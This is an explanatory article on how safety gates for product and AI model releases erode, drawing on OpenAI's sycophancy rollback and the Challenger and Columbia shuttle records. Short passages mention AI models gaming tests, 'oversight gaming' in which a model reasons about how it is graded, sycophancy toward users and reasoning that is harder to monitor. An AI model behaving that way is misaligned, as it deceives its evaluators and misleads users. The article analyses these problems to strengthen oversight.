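# How launch gates weaken: waivers, redefined thresholds and the normalization of deviance in product and AI model releases

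## What a launch gate is, and four ways it can weaken without cheating

A launch gate is a decision point at which an organisation blocks a release unless the product meets stated conditions. Space agencies, manufacturers and software companies use them, and since September 2023 a growing number of AI developers have published similar rules for their models.

A launch gate can fail even when every result is honest, because managers grant exceptions, engineers explain failures away, committees move the limits, or everyone gets used to a fault that once worried them. The standard case is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 after it had repeatedly cleared shuttle flights despite damage to the seals in the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied that history, called it *normalization of deviance* when a group gradually comes to treat repeated departures from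 its own standard as normal.

### The parts of a gate

Stage-Gate describes a product-development method in which a project team brings a summary of its work to named gatekeepers, who judge it against fixed criteria and choose go, kill, hold or recycle. Most of those criteria are commercial, such as market attractiveness and financial reward. A launch gate has the same structure but comes just before release, and the criteria that matter here concern safety and quality.

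Such a gate has four parts: a measure, such as the share of test questions a product fails; a threshold that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones; a consequence of failing, which is that the release does not go ahead; and a person or body that decides. The measure, threshold and consequence together make up a *blocking criterion*, and one gate may contain dozens of them.

If failing a test has no consequence, the test only supplies information. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, distinguishes such tests from the company's blocking evaluations, which dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception served "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly".

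Sometimes a company does withhold a model that falls short. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The quoted phrase in the headline gives neither a measure nor a threshold, so an outsider can't reconstruct the criterion from it alone.

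### How an AI model update gets tested and approved

A chat model keeps changing after its first release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers fine-tune a pre-trained base model on examples of ideal answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

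The resulting candidate goes through several checks. Offline evaluations run it on prepared sets of prompts. Experienced staff talk to it at length and look for problems that don't show up in the scores (OpenAI calls these "vibe checks"). It then goes through safety evaluations, which for the most capable models include tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as well as red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Finally, the company gives the candidate to a small number of real users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings and usage. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company has automated a growing part of this testing to keep pace with more frequent updates, while experts still check that the automated tests measure the right things.

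In April 2025 these checks gave conflicting results. Offline results for a GPT‑4o update looked good and the A/B users liked it, but some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users by validating whatever they express, including doubts, anger and impulsive plans, so there was no failed criterion to override. The company went with the positive user signals, completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. It afterwards said the launch had been the wrong call and committed to blocking releases over such behaviour, even on qualitative evidence.

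Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Gates now also come earlier in the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers.

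Outside organisations test some models too, often in a hurry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the nonprofit SecureBio had agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release but got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Two kinds of document make parts of this visible. One is the *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards or a halt. The *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine state conditions for halting a deployment, and all twelve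 provide for updating the policy, so each includes a way to change the gate. Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

Few of these frameworks rely on a test score alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Whether the model has crossed it then depends on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". There is a decent reason for this, since a test can be methodologically weak and other evidence may correct it. But it makes the decision depend less on the threshold and more on the person who decides.

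A *system card* is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on many evaluations and discloses that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. The card for the later GPT‑6.2 models, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes regressions in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A *regression* is a behaviour on which a new version does worse than the one it replaces. A score can fall without crossing the threshold, so a regression is not necessarily a failed criterion. Cards vary in how much they disclose, and NPR notes that they can give little detail on how the developer reached a result.

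### Four routes to release

The following company and its figures are invented. The company runs a chat assistant that has had trouble with sycophancy, so it adopts a rule that no update can be released if the model endorses users' false or harmful claims on more than 25 of 500 test prompts (5%). The current model fails on 20 prompts, or 4%. A new candidate is better at coding and popular with trial users, but it fails on 30, or 6%. The vice-president for product makes the release decision, and under the rule the candidate cannot be released.

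She can still approve the release. Her note records the 6%, promises a fix in the next update, and leaves the 5% rule in force for that update. This is a *waiver*, a decision by someone with authority to release a product that has not met a criterion. It suspends the consequence once and leaves the measure and threshold unchanged. NASA's Software Engineering Handbook defines a waiver similarly, as a documented authorization that intentionally releases a project from a requirement already under configuration control, meaning formally fixed. The handbook calls an authorization granted before that point a "deviation" and says that neither kind is permanent.

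Alternatively, nobody signs anything, and the team reads the 30 failed answers one by one. The reviewers conclude that in six of them the model was only being polite and did not endorse the user's claim. That leaves 24 failures, or 4.8%, and the candidate passes. This is a *reinterpretation*, a judgement that a failed result does not count as a failure. The prompts, the grading rule and the 5% limit stay the same, but the team reclassifies particular results before comparing the total with the limit. The reviewers may well be right about all six, but they have not checked the 470 passed answers with the same care, and a second look at those might find endorsements that the first grading missed.

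A *redefinition* goes to the rule itself, by changing the measure, the threshold, the baseline or the consequence. The company has plenty of choice here:

- It raises the limit to 7%.
- It drops the 60 hardest prompts as unrealistic. If 12 of the candidate's failures were among them, 18 failures in 440 remain, about 4.1%.
- It replaces the fixed limit with a comparison, so that an update may score up to two percentage points worse than the model now in service. The candidate just passes, and the next one may then score 8%.
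- It turns the block into a warning.

Unlike a waiver, any of these changes stays in force after the release, so the next candidate is judged by the new rule. Unless somebody has kept the old rule on file, a score that would once have stopped a launch no longer shows up as a failure.

The last way a gate can weaken involves no decision. An engineer logs the result as a known issue, "agrees too readily in long chats". The team has had similar tickets open for months, and the candidate ships with this one still open. This is a *tolerated anomaly*, an observation that the design or specification did not allow for and that people accept without fixing. The measure, threshold and consequence are all intact on paper, but the gate no longer has a person who decides, because nobody asks the vice-president to rule on the 6%.

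Anomalies can also turn up where no criterion covers them. The GPT‑4o testers' unease is close to a real example, but not a pure one, because OpenAI did weigh their doubts before launching the model.

### How this differs from gaming

Gaming means fitting the product to the test. Suppose the invented company trains its candidate on the 500 prompts, or on near copies of them. The candidate now fails on only 10 prompts, or 2%, and passes easily, but it agrees with real users as readily as before. Every part of the gate is still in place, but the result no longer indicates how the candidate behaves in real conversations.

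A launch gate can weaken without any intent to deceive. Business Standard, reporting on research by the AI developer Anthropic, describes test questions that end up in a model's training data, and models that find a shortcut to a passing score without showing the behaviour the test was meant to measure. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

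Testing the candidate on new prompts has a good chance of exposing a gamed score. It would do little to expose the four routes, because the candidate's weakness was already clear and new prompts would mostly confirm it. The evidence for those is in what people did after they had the result: who signed, which answers they regraded, when the limit changed, and how long the ticket stayed open.

### Why a changed gate is not in itself a fault

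So far the vice-president may have done nothing wrong, because criteria can be badly chosen. Business Standard gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm. It would do well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in distress may need an empathetic answer and a pointer to human help. A company with such a test in its gate should redefine the measure, whether its next model then scores better or worse.

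A test may also need to be corrected or retired. If eight of the candidate's 30 failures came from prompts with a wrong answer key, which marked the model down for agreeing with something true, then the correct count is 22, or 4.4%, and the candidate should pass. Such corrections are ordinary in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on a set of health evaluations because of a misconfiguration. It has also retired two older tests of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads), saying that recent models had saturated them, which means that nearly all models scored close to full marks and the tests could no longer tell them apart. Even a justified change to a test makes it harder to see whether the standard has slipped. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones,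 because its datasets, graders and policies change over time.

Some exceptions are right. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) holds projects to every requirement unless someone formally grants relief, but it calls asking for relief "an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". The request must give the reasons, the resulting change in risk, other ways to manage that risk, and whether and when the project will comply. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk must formally agree to it. Under rules like these, there could be a good case for releasing the invented candidate. If the current model gives dangerous advice on drug doses and the candidate does not, holding back the update also harms people, and ten more sycophantic answers in 500 may be the smaller harm.

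One objection to all this flexibility is that it defeats the purpose of fixing 5% in advance, which is to settle the matter before anyone has a finished product to defend. If the people who want to ship can reopen the limit whenever a product misses it, the limit binds only the products that would have passed anyway. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't justify keeping a faulty answer key. It matters for deciding who may make the change, when, and on what grounds.

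Changes also accumulate. *Drift* is the distance between the standard a company now applies and the one it first adopted, whatever the cause. A well-founded correction can add to drift just as a bad excuse can, so drift alone does not show that a gate has weakened. It is hard to tell at the time whether a change is justified or merely lets the standard slide. Earlier exceptions look reckless after an accident and sensible after a quiet launch, but the vice-president has to decide before she knows the outcome, based on 30 failed answers, somebody's reason for releasing anyway, and a launch date.

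She can ask for a reason that could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For the invented waiver, such conditions might be a score above 6% on fresh prompts, or no fix within 30 days. "Trial users like it" has no such conditions and could equally be used to justify releasing a candidate at 9%.

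## The Challenger O-ring record: how a blocking problem was cleared flight after flight

In 1984 NASA's managers cleared the shuttle to fly with damaged booster seals because their contractor had calculated that the damage could not go deeper than 0.090 inch. That limit could be proved wrong, and in 1985 a flight came back with 0.171 inch gone from one seal, but they kept flying. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, collected the memos and questioned the people who had written them. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the commission's 1986 report, traces the problem to the design of a joint.

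### A joint that opened instead of closing

Morton Thiokol built the motors of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in Utah and sent them to Florida by rail, in segments. At each *field joint*, where two segments met, a steel tongue on one rim sat in a groove on the other. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap, and putty filled the space on the side facing the burning fuel. Another pair of rings sealed the joint between the motor case and the nozzle.

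At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the putty outward and compress the air in front of it. The air would then force the first ring (the primary) into the gap. If the primary leaked, the pressure would seat the secondary ring in the same way. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rubber at all.

In September 1977 engineers filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The pressure bent the tongue and the groove away from each other, a movement the engineers called *joint rotation*, and opened the joint by as much as 0.052 inch at the primary ring. They had calculated that pressure would bend the two parts toward each other and squeeze the rings harder. Joint rotation meant that the rings lost their squeeze in the first fraction of a second after ignition, when they had to seal.

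Thiokol saw no design flaw in this. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, the company had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and they leaked only in the last few. Its engineers blamed the repeated cycling, which no flight motor would go through. They reported that "the burst test was a complete success and met all the design requirements", then said in the next sentence that the joint seals had failed. Their reinterpretation was plausible, since 20 cycles is harsh treatment for a rubber ring.

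Some engineers at Marshall, which ran the booster project for NASA, disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the joint's tongue. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, reported that joint rotation could pull the secondary ring completely off its sealing surface. The commission found no reply to Miller.

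Marshall's managers gave more weight to the test firings, in which whole motors burned on a stand without leaking. But those firings made the joint look better than it was, because crews assembled the test motors horizontally and engineers could then crawl inside and pack extra putty into any voids. Nobody did this for a flight motor. In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for firings at temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and for a burst test with one O-ring removed. The shuttle program answered that tests already done or under way satisfied the intent of the request.

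### The backup that NASA struck off its list

NASA graded shuttle components by the consequences of their failure. According to the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, *Criticality 1* meant that a component's failure would cause the loss of the vehicle or the lives of the crew. *Criticality 1R* meant that the component had a backup and the same loss would follow if both failed. The blocking criterion was a 1977 requirement that nearly every flight subsystem be at least "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully. A Criticality 1 part didn't meet that requirement, so it could fly only with a waiver.

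In November 1980 NASA listed the booster joint as 1R, but wrote in the same entry that joint rotation made the secondary ring lose compression once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Nobody knew whether the ring would then seal if the primary failed. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle program, told the commission that he would have graded the joint 1 based on that wording. Further tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's management of what Ray had been saying for more than four years, and Marshall changed the grade to 1 on 17 December 1982.

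The joint now failed the 1977 requirement, so the next flight needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at NASA headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, and STS-6 lifted off on 4 April. Aldrich and another official said NASA had approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection between the waiver and the flight. He said he had signed it when everyone thought the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

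The people who approved the waiver still believed in the backup. Glynn Lunney, then the program manager, had assumed that "there really would be redundancy most of the time". Judson Lovingood of Marshall said the joint lost its backup only if the dimensions of its parts combined badly, and even then the secondary O-ring could still seat during the first 170 milliseconds or so. This view had a real basis in physics, but NASA's grading always assumed the most adverse conditions, so a backup that worked except in the worst case did not count as a backup. The commission also did not find this exception for unlucky dimensions in the list of critical items or in the waiver.

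The waiver did little to draw attention to the joint because so many others were in force. In the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall from November 1982, counted 829 Criticality 1 waivers for the whole shuttle and 213 for the boosters. When a commissioner asked which mattered most, Mulloy said NASA was only then working that out, and that eighteen months earlier he would have named the nozzle.

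Neil Armstrong, the commission's vice chairman, asked Mulloy whether the joints on Challenger had been rated 1 or 1R. Mulloy conceded that in the cold of that morning the secondary ring might not have worked once the joint had opened. When another commissioner pressed him, he said, "It was 1R, sir." He gave that answer four weeks after the accident and more than three years after Marshall had changed the rating from 1R to 1. Marshall's problem reports still listed the joints as 1R on 7 March 1986.

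### From no erosion to 0.090 inch

The first O-ring damage came before the waiver, on the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981. Inspectors found that hot gas had eroded 0.053 inch of a primary ring in a field joint, about a fifth of its thickness. NASA never found deeper erosion on a field-joint primary ring from any booster it recovered.

Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review in stages. Contractors certified their hardware at Level IV, project managers such as Mulloy reviewed it at Level III, the program manager in Houston reviewed it at Level II, and the associate administrator for space flight chaired the final review at Level I. Nobody raised the burned ring at any level for STS-3, and Marshall did not assign it a number in its problem-tracking system. The shuttle flew again without anyone having decided whether the damage was acceptable.

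The next field-joint erosion came on flight 41-B in February 1984 (NASA had changed its flight numbering), and a nozzle joint also had erosion. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, so the next launch needed a justification. Thiokol believed that holes in the putty let a thin jet of hot gas strike one spot on the ring, and it calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Marshall concluded in its record that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", and on 30 March 1984 the Level I review accepted that the next flight might also have some erosion.

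The design had allowed no erosion, but the limit had been redefined as 0.090 inch, the worst case predicted. The readiness reviews had relied on a test at 0.095 inch, and Al Keel, the commission's executive director, put the gap between the two at about five and a half percent. Mulloy preferred to cite a factor of two and a half, comparing the deepest burn so far in a field joint, 0.053 inch, with a later test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inch missing. Keel's figure seems the fairer way to judge the reviews because it compares the worst predicted case with the test they relied on.

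Some engineers objected at the time. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that Thiokol had not produced the data to justify its confidence in a degraded ring. George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, reminded Mulloy that the older Titan rocket had flown over a thousand such joints without failure, and said he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. Headquarters ordered a formal review of the seals, due by 30 May 1984. The final answer came on 19 August 1985, and the shuttle flew eight times between those dates.

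One of those eight was flight 51-C, which launched in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53 degrees, the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, considered this far more serious than the earlier burns. A jet that strikes a sealed ring removes a little rubber. Erosion is much faster when gas flows past a ring that hasn't sealed yet, and the ring has to seal before too much of it is gone.

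Thiokol told Marshall that the next flight could behave in the same way and that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". By the Level I review, Thiokol's 18 pages of analysis had become a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, even though the 1983 waiver had removed the requirement for the joint to be redundant.

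### 0.171 inch and the leak check

On 25 June 1985 engineers in Utah opened the left nozzle joint of flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary had held but had lost 0.032 inch. At a review in February, the predicted maximum losses for nozzle joints were 0.070 inch for the primary ring and 0.004 inch for the secondary, so the damage was more than twice the maximum for the primary and eight times the maximum for the secondary. Mulloy explained afterwards that the earlier limit of 0.090 inch applied only to a ring that sealed.

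Sally Ride, an astronaut and member of the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the 51-B ring had probably been bad from the start and that the inspection had missed it. Crews checked each joint after assembly by pumping air between the two rings and seeing whether the pressure held. At 100 psi the putty could hold the pressure by itself and hide a ring that didn't seal, but at 200 psi the air would always blow through the putty, so a joint that passed had a working ring. NASA was already using 200 psi on the field joints and now required it on the nozzle joints too.

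This explanation may well have been right for that ring. But air blowing through the putty leaves holes, which let hot gas reach the rings. The Rogers Commission compared the nozzle joints' record at different check pressures. O-ring damage or gas leakage occurred in a nozzle joint on 12 percent of flights with the check at 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. The field joints had one such case in the first nine flights, but after the change to 200 psi, more than half of all missions had one.

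The numbers are small (the 88 percent is seven flights out of eight), and the pressure wasn't the only change. In the same period NASA also stopped inspecting O-rings at the launch site, switched to a different putty, reused more casings and brought in a new assembly contractor. The commission acknowledged that any of these changes, alone or in combination, could have raised the anomaly rate. But there was direct evidence of the mechanism, since observers had photographed the holes blown by the higher pressure before a test firing in May 1985.

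Thiokol knew that the higher test pressure was linked to more erosion. Its engineer Brian Russell had made the connection in April 1984, and when a commissioner put it to him that erosion increased after the change, he replied, "We realized that." There was a case for accepting more erosion, because a properly tested ring that then loses some rubber may be safer than one that nobody has properly tested. But raising the pressure could not cure erosion. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator, nevertheless left the Level I review of July 1985 believing that the higher pressure would minimize or eliminate the problem. By then, crews had tested four nozzle joints at 200 psi, and all four had eroded.

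### The launch constraint of July 1985

After the discovery on 51-B, Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee placed a *launch constraint* on the shuttle. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, any open problem rated Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight.

Mulloy described a much weaker requirement to the commission. He understood a constraint to mean that he had to present the latest observations at the readiness review and show that they were "within our experience base" and that the earlier analysis still held. This requirement gets weaker as the damage gets worse, because each flight with deeper damage widens the range of experience against which managers judge the next one. Russell had a third understanding, that a launch could not go ahead until everyone agreed that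 the problem was under control.

Mulloy kept the launch constraint open and waived it for all six flights between 10 July 1985 and Challenger and, by his own account, for Challenger too. He had imposed the constraint himself, and he told the commission that he also had the ultimate responsibility for waiving it. Marshall could have argued from the written definition that the failure on 51-B would not recur if the 200 psi check caught every bad ring, but Mulloy did not declare the problem resolved on that ground.

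The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, where the secondary ring still counted as a backup. It did not cover the field joint, which officially had no backup. Boisjoly wrote to his vice president on 31 July that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would mean loss of life. The Rogers Commission calculated that if erosion in a field joint had exceeded its prediction by as much as it had in the nozzle joint, the ring would have lost 0.225 inch, most of its thickness.

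According to the Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, neither Moore at Level I nor Aldrich at Level II knew of the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger for flight. But on 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters officials on every earlier case of seal erosion. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" and concluded that it was safe to continue flying. The commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch, so headquarters shares the blame with those who kept the constraint to themselves.

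### Closing the file on an open problem

By December 1985 the problem reports on erosion had been open for many months, and every flight review had to discuss them. As Russell understood it, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Closing a problem normally meant that someone had corrected it and verified the correction, but a Thiokol task force was still testing ideas for a new seal. Russell nevertheless wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closure, and on 10 December the company sent Marshall a formal request. When Rogers asked him why he would close a problem that he was still trying to fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

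Mulloy testified that he rejected the request because the problem was not resolved. But while the letter was out for review, the staff who ran the tracking system logged it as received, and on 23 January 1986 they marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. The quality office relied on that system to tell each review which problems were open, so it gave no notice of the erosion problem for Challenger. The Rogers Commission concluded that the shuttle flew "without any record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint".

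### Which rules people broke

Much of this happened through proper channels, with charts and signatures. But the commission also documented breaches and irregularities:

- Marshall did not track the erosion on STS-2 as it tracked other flight anomalies, and the readiness reviews for STS-3 left it out.
- Officials handled the 1983 waiver outside the formal Program Requirements Control Board, although representatives of the board signed it.
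- Marshall did not report the 1985 launch constraint to Level II, as NASA's problem-reporting rules required.
- The booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly in its reports to Level II, so it never went through the formal close-out that every flight anomaly needed.

Other omissions may have been within the rules, because in March 1983 the program office in Houston reduced what Level III had to report to it. Level III had previously been required to report all problems except those with hardware that was not critical to flight. The new requirement covered only problems with hardware shared by several projects and with the interfaces between their hardware, which left out flight safety problems and trends. The director of safety at Houston later explained that the aim had been to streamline the system for routine operations. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's reporting requirements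 were spread across numerous documents, with little agreement on which of them applied.

NASA's historians disputed the commission's main conclusion that managers at Marshall knew of a hazard and failed to pass it on. In *The Challenger Accident*, they argue that the managers had studied the joint, concluded that it was safe and told their superiors so, and that the commission interpreted this history in hindsight. Even Ray, the joint's most persistent critic, said he felt free to pick up the phone and talk to anybody. Their argument fits the testimony about the backup, which sounds like that of people who were mistaken rather than hiding something. It is a weaker excuse for not reporting the launch constraint, since Marshall had to tell Level II about it whether or not it thought the joint was dangerous. Any explanation based on gradual habituation, including Vaughan's, also has to account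 for such breaches.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was well below freezing. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. In bench tests the previous year, a compressed ring at 100 degrees had stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

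Mulloy found the conclusion illogical. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, and he objected that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

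Thiokol came back and recommended launching. Its managers argued that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Lund told the Rogers Commission that the usual roles had been reversed that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove it because nobody had flown or tested the complete joint at that temperature.

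Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone shortly before midnight about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. He testified that no launch rule had been violated, so no waiver was required. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning with its joints at about 31 degrees. A field joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and 73 seconds into the flight the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

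## What "normalization of deviance" claims, and how well it holds

When Diane Vaughan began to study the Challenger decision, she was looking for a case in which an organisation broke its own rules, and the Rogers Commission seemed to have described one. But according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the National Archives documents that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), Vaughan argues that the accident was a mistake produced by NASA's ordinary way of working.

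### The argument

People now often use *normalization of deviance* for any habit of skipping safety procedures. Vaughan's claim was narrower. It was the hardware that deviated, because it did not perform as its designers had expected, and engineers normalized this by deciding, through the proper procedure, that the shuttle could fly anyway. In her account they went through the same five steps again and again:

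1. A signal of potential danger appears, such as a burned O-ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the potential danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

If the shuttle comes back safely, the flight becomes evidence at the next review. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, describes the first acceptance as a precedent for all later ones. Once reviewers have agreed that an O-ring may burn a little, they stop asking why it burns and instead ask whether the latest burn exceeds what they have already accepted. Colleagues know who made the earlier decisions, which makes those decisions harder to reverse. Newcomers who object hear the reasoning, learn that this is how things are done, and often go along with it.

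The argument rests on three premises:

- Reviewers judge each anomaly against the condition they last accepted.
- They believe they are following the rules.
- The total change is visible only to someone who compares the present condition with the original standard, and nothing in the procedure makes anyone do so.

If all three hold, small steps that each look reasonable can lead an organisation to accept a risk it would have refused if someone had proposed it all at once. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest.

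Vaughan's premise that reviewers compared each burned ring with the last one describes NASA's reviews of late 1985 better than those of early 1984. The reviewers also had Thiokol's calculated limit of 0.090 inch, which did not depend on what they had accepted before. They fell back on experience when the damage exceeded that limit.

She also explains why the evidence did not alarm anyone. Some signals were *mixed*, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were *weak*, because they came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again, such as the cold before the January 1985 launch. When damage became frequent, the signals became *routine*, and engineers took the repetition to mean that the machine was behaving as predicted.

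The theory risks explaining too much, because it covers damage that is rare, intermittent or frequent, which is most of the possibilities. It contrasts these with strong signals, where a fault is obviously connected to losing the vehicle. NASA stopped flying when it found one. But after an accident, investigators also apply the word "strong" to earlier incidents that engineers had analysed and dismissed, and in those cases the label partly reflects hindsight.

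### Two layers above the engineers

Vaughan's explanation has three layers. The lowest is the engineers' and managers' repeated decisions, and above it is the *culture of production*. Budget and policy decisions made outside NASA turned it from a technical agency into one where cost and schedule counted alongside engineering. NASA would still halt flights to repair a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not delay the schedule for a thorough analysis of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People who had followed all the rules also believed they had done everything possible for safety, which added to their confidence.

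The remaining layer is *structural secrecy*, in which the way an organisation is divided can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people overseeing it, even though nobody is concealing anything. Senior reviewers at NASA relied on the project's own engineers for the analysis, so each level of the Flight Readiness Review started from the conclusions of the level below. The internal safety office could not run its own tests, and it got its money and authority from the organisation it was supposed to check. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally.

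Vaughan rejects the idea that middle managers kept bad news from the top. She argues that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and its history. That is broadly right, but not everyone there knew about the 1985 launch constraint, so ordinary failure to report also played some part.

### Columbia and the foam

In January 2003, seventeen years after the Challenger disaster, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. The damage caused Columbia to break apart during re-entry, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the history of the foam with that of Challenger's O-rings and concludes that engineers and managers had normalized both problems.

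Under the original rule, the shuttle's tank was to shed no debris from its critical zone except material lost through normal heating. Designers had assumed that only tiny pieces would ever hit the orbiter, whose tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that workers replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers later said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance.

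Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-sculpted block near the front attachment between the tank and the orbiter. In June 1983, a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off. NASA recorded it as an in-flight anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles. The closure papers covered the damage to the orbiter but not why the foam had come off.

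In 1990 reviewers began calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning maintenance between flights. Two years later a piece of foam 26 inches long caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed its record of the event by calling the damage an accepted risk, and another closed its own by stating that foam loss was not a safety issue. The offices disagreed about whether there was a danger, but either conclusion was enough to let the next shuttle fly. After two flights in 1993, managers called foam debris "in-family," meaning within the engineers' experience. Under NASA's definition, even a result outside the limits could be in-family if the program approved it.

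In October 2002 a chunk of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA had recorded every earlier bipod loss it knew about as an in-flight anomaly, and its photo analysts recommended doing the same for this one. The control board refused and instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. The readiness documents for Columbia did not mention the October foam loss because the rules did not require reviewers to discuss an open action.

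The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went through the reasons for continuing to fly line by line and showed that they were poor. According to one chart, the design of the ramp had not changed, but it had. The chart also listed the experience of the workers who applied the foam, and the fact that the probability of losing foam was no higher or lower than on previous flights. An unchanged probability could equally have been an argument for stopping. NASA's safety office put the probability that the ramp would hold at 99 percent. Its calculation treated the left and right ramps alike, although nobody had seen foam come off the right one, and it left out three earlier losses from the left. The board found seven losses in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA had overlooked two of the seven until the board asked it to go back through the film.

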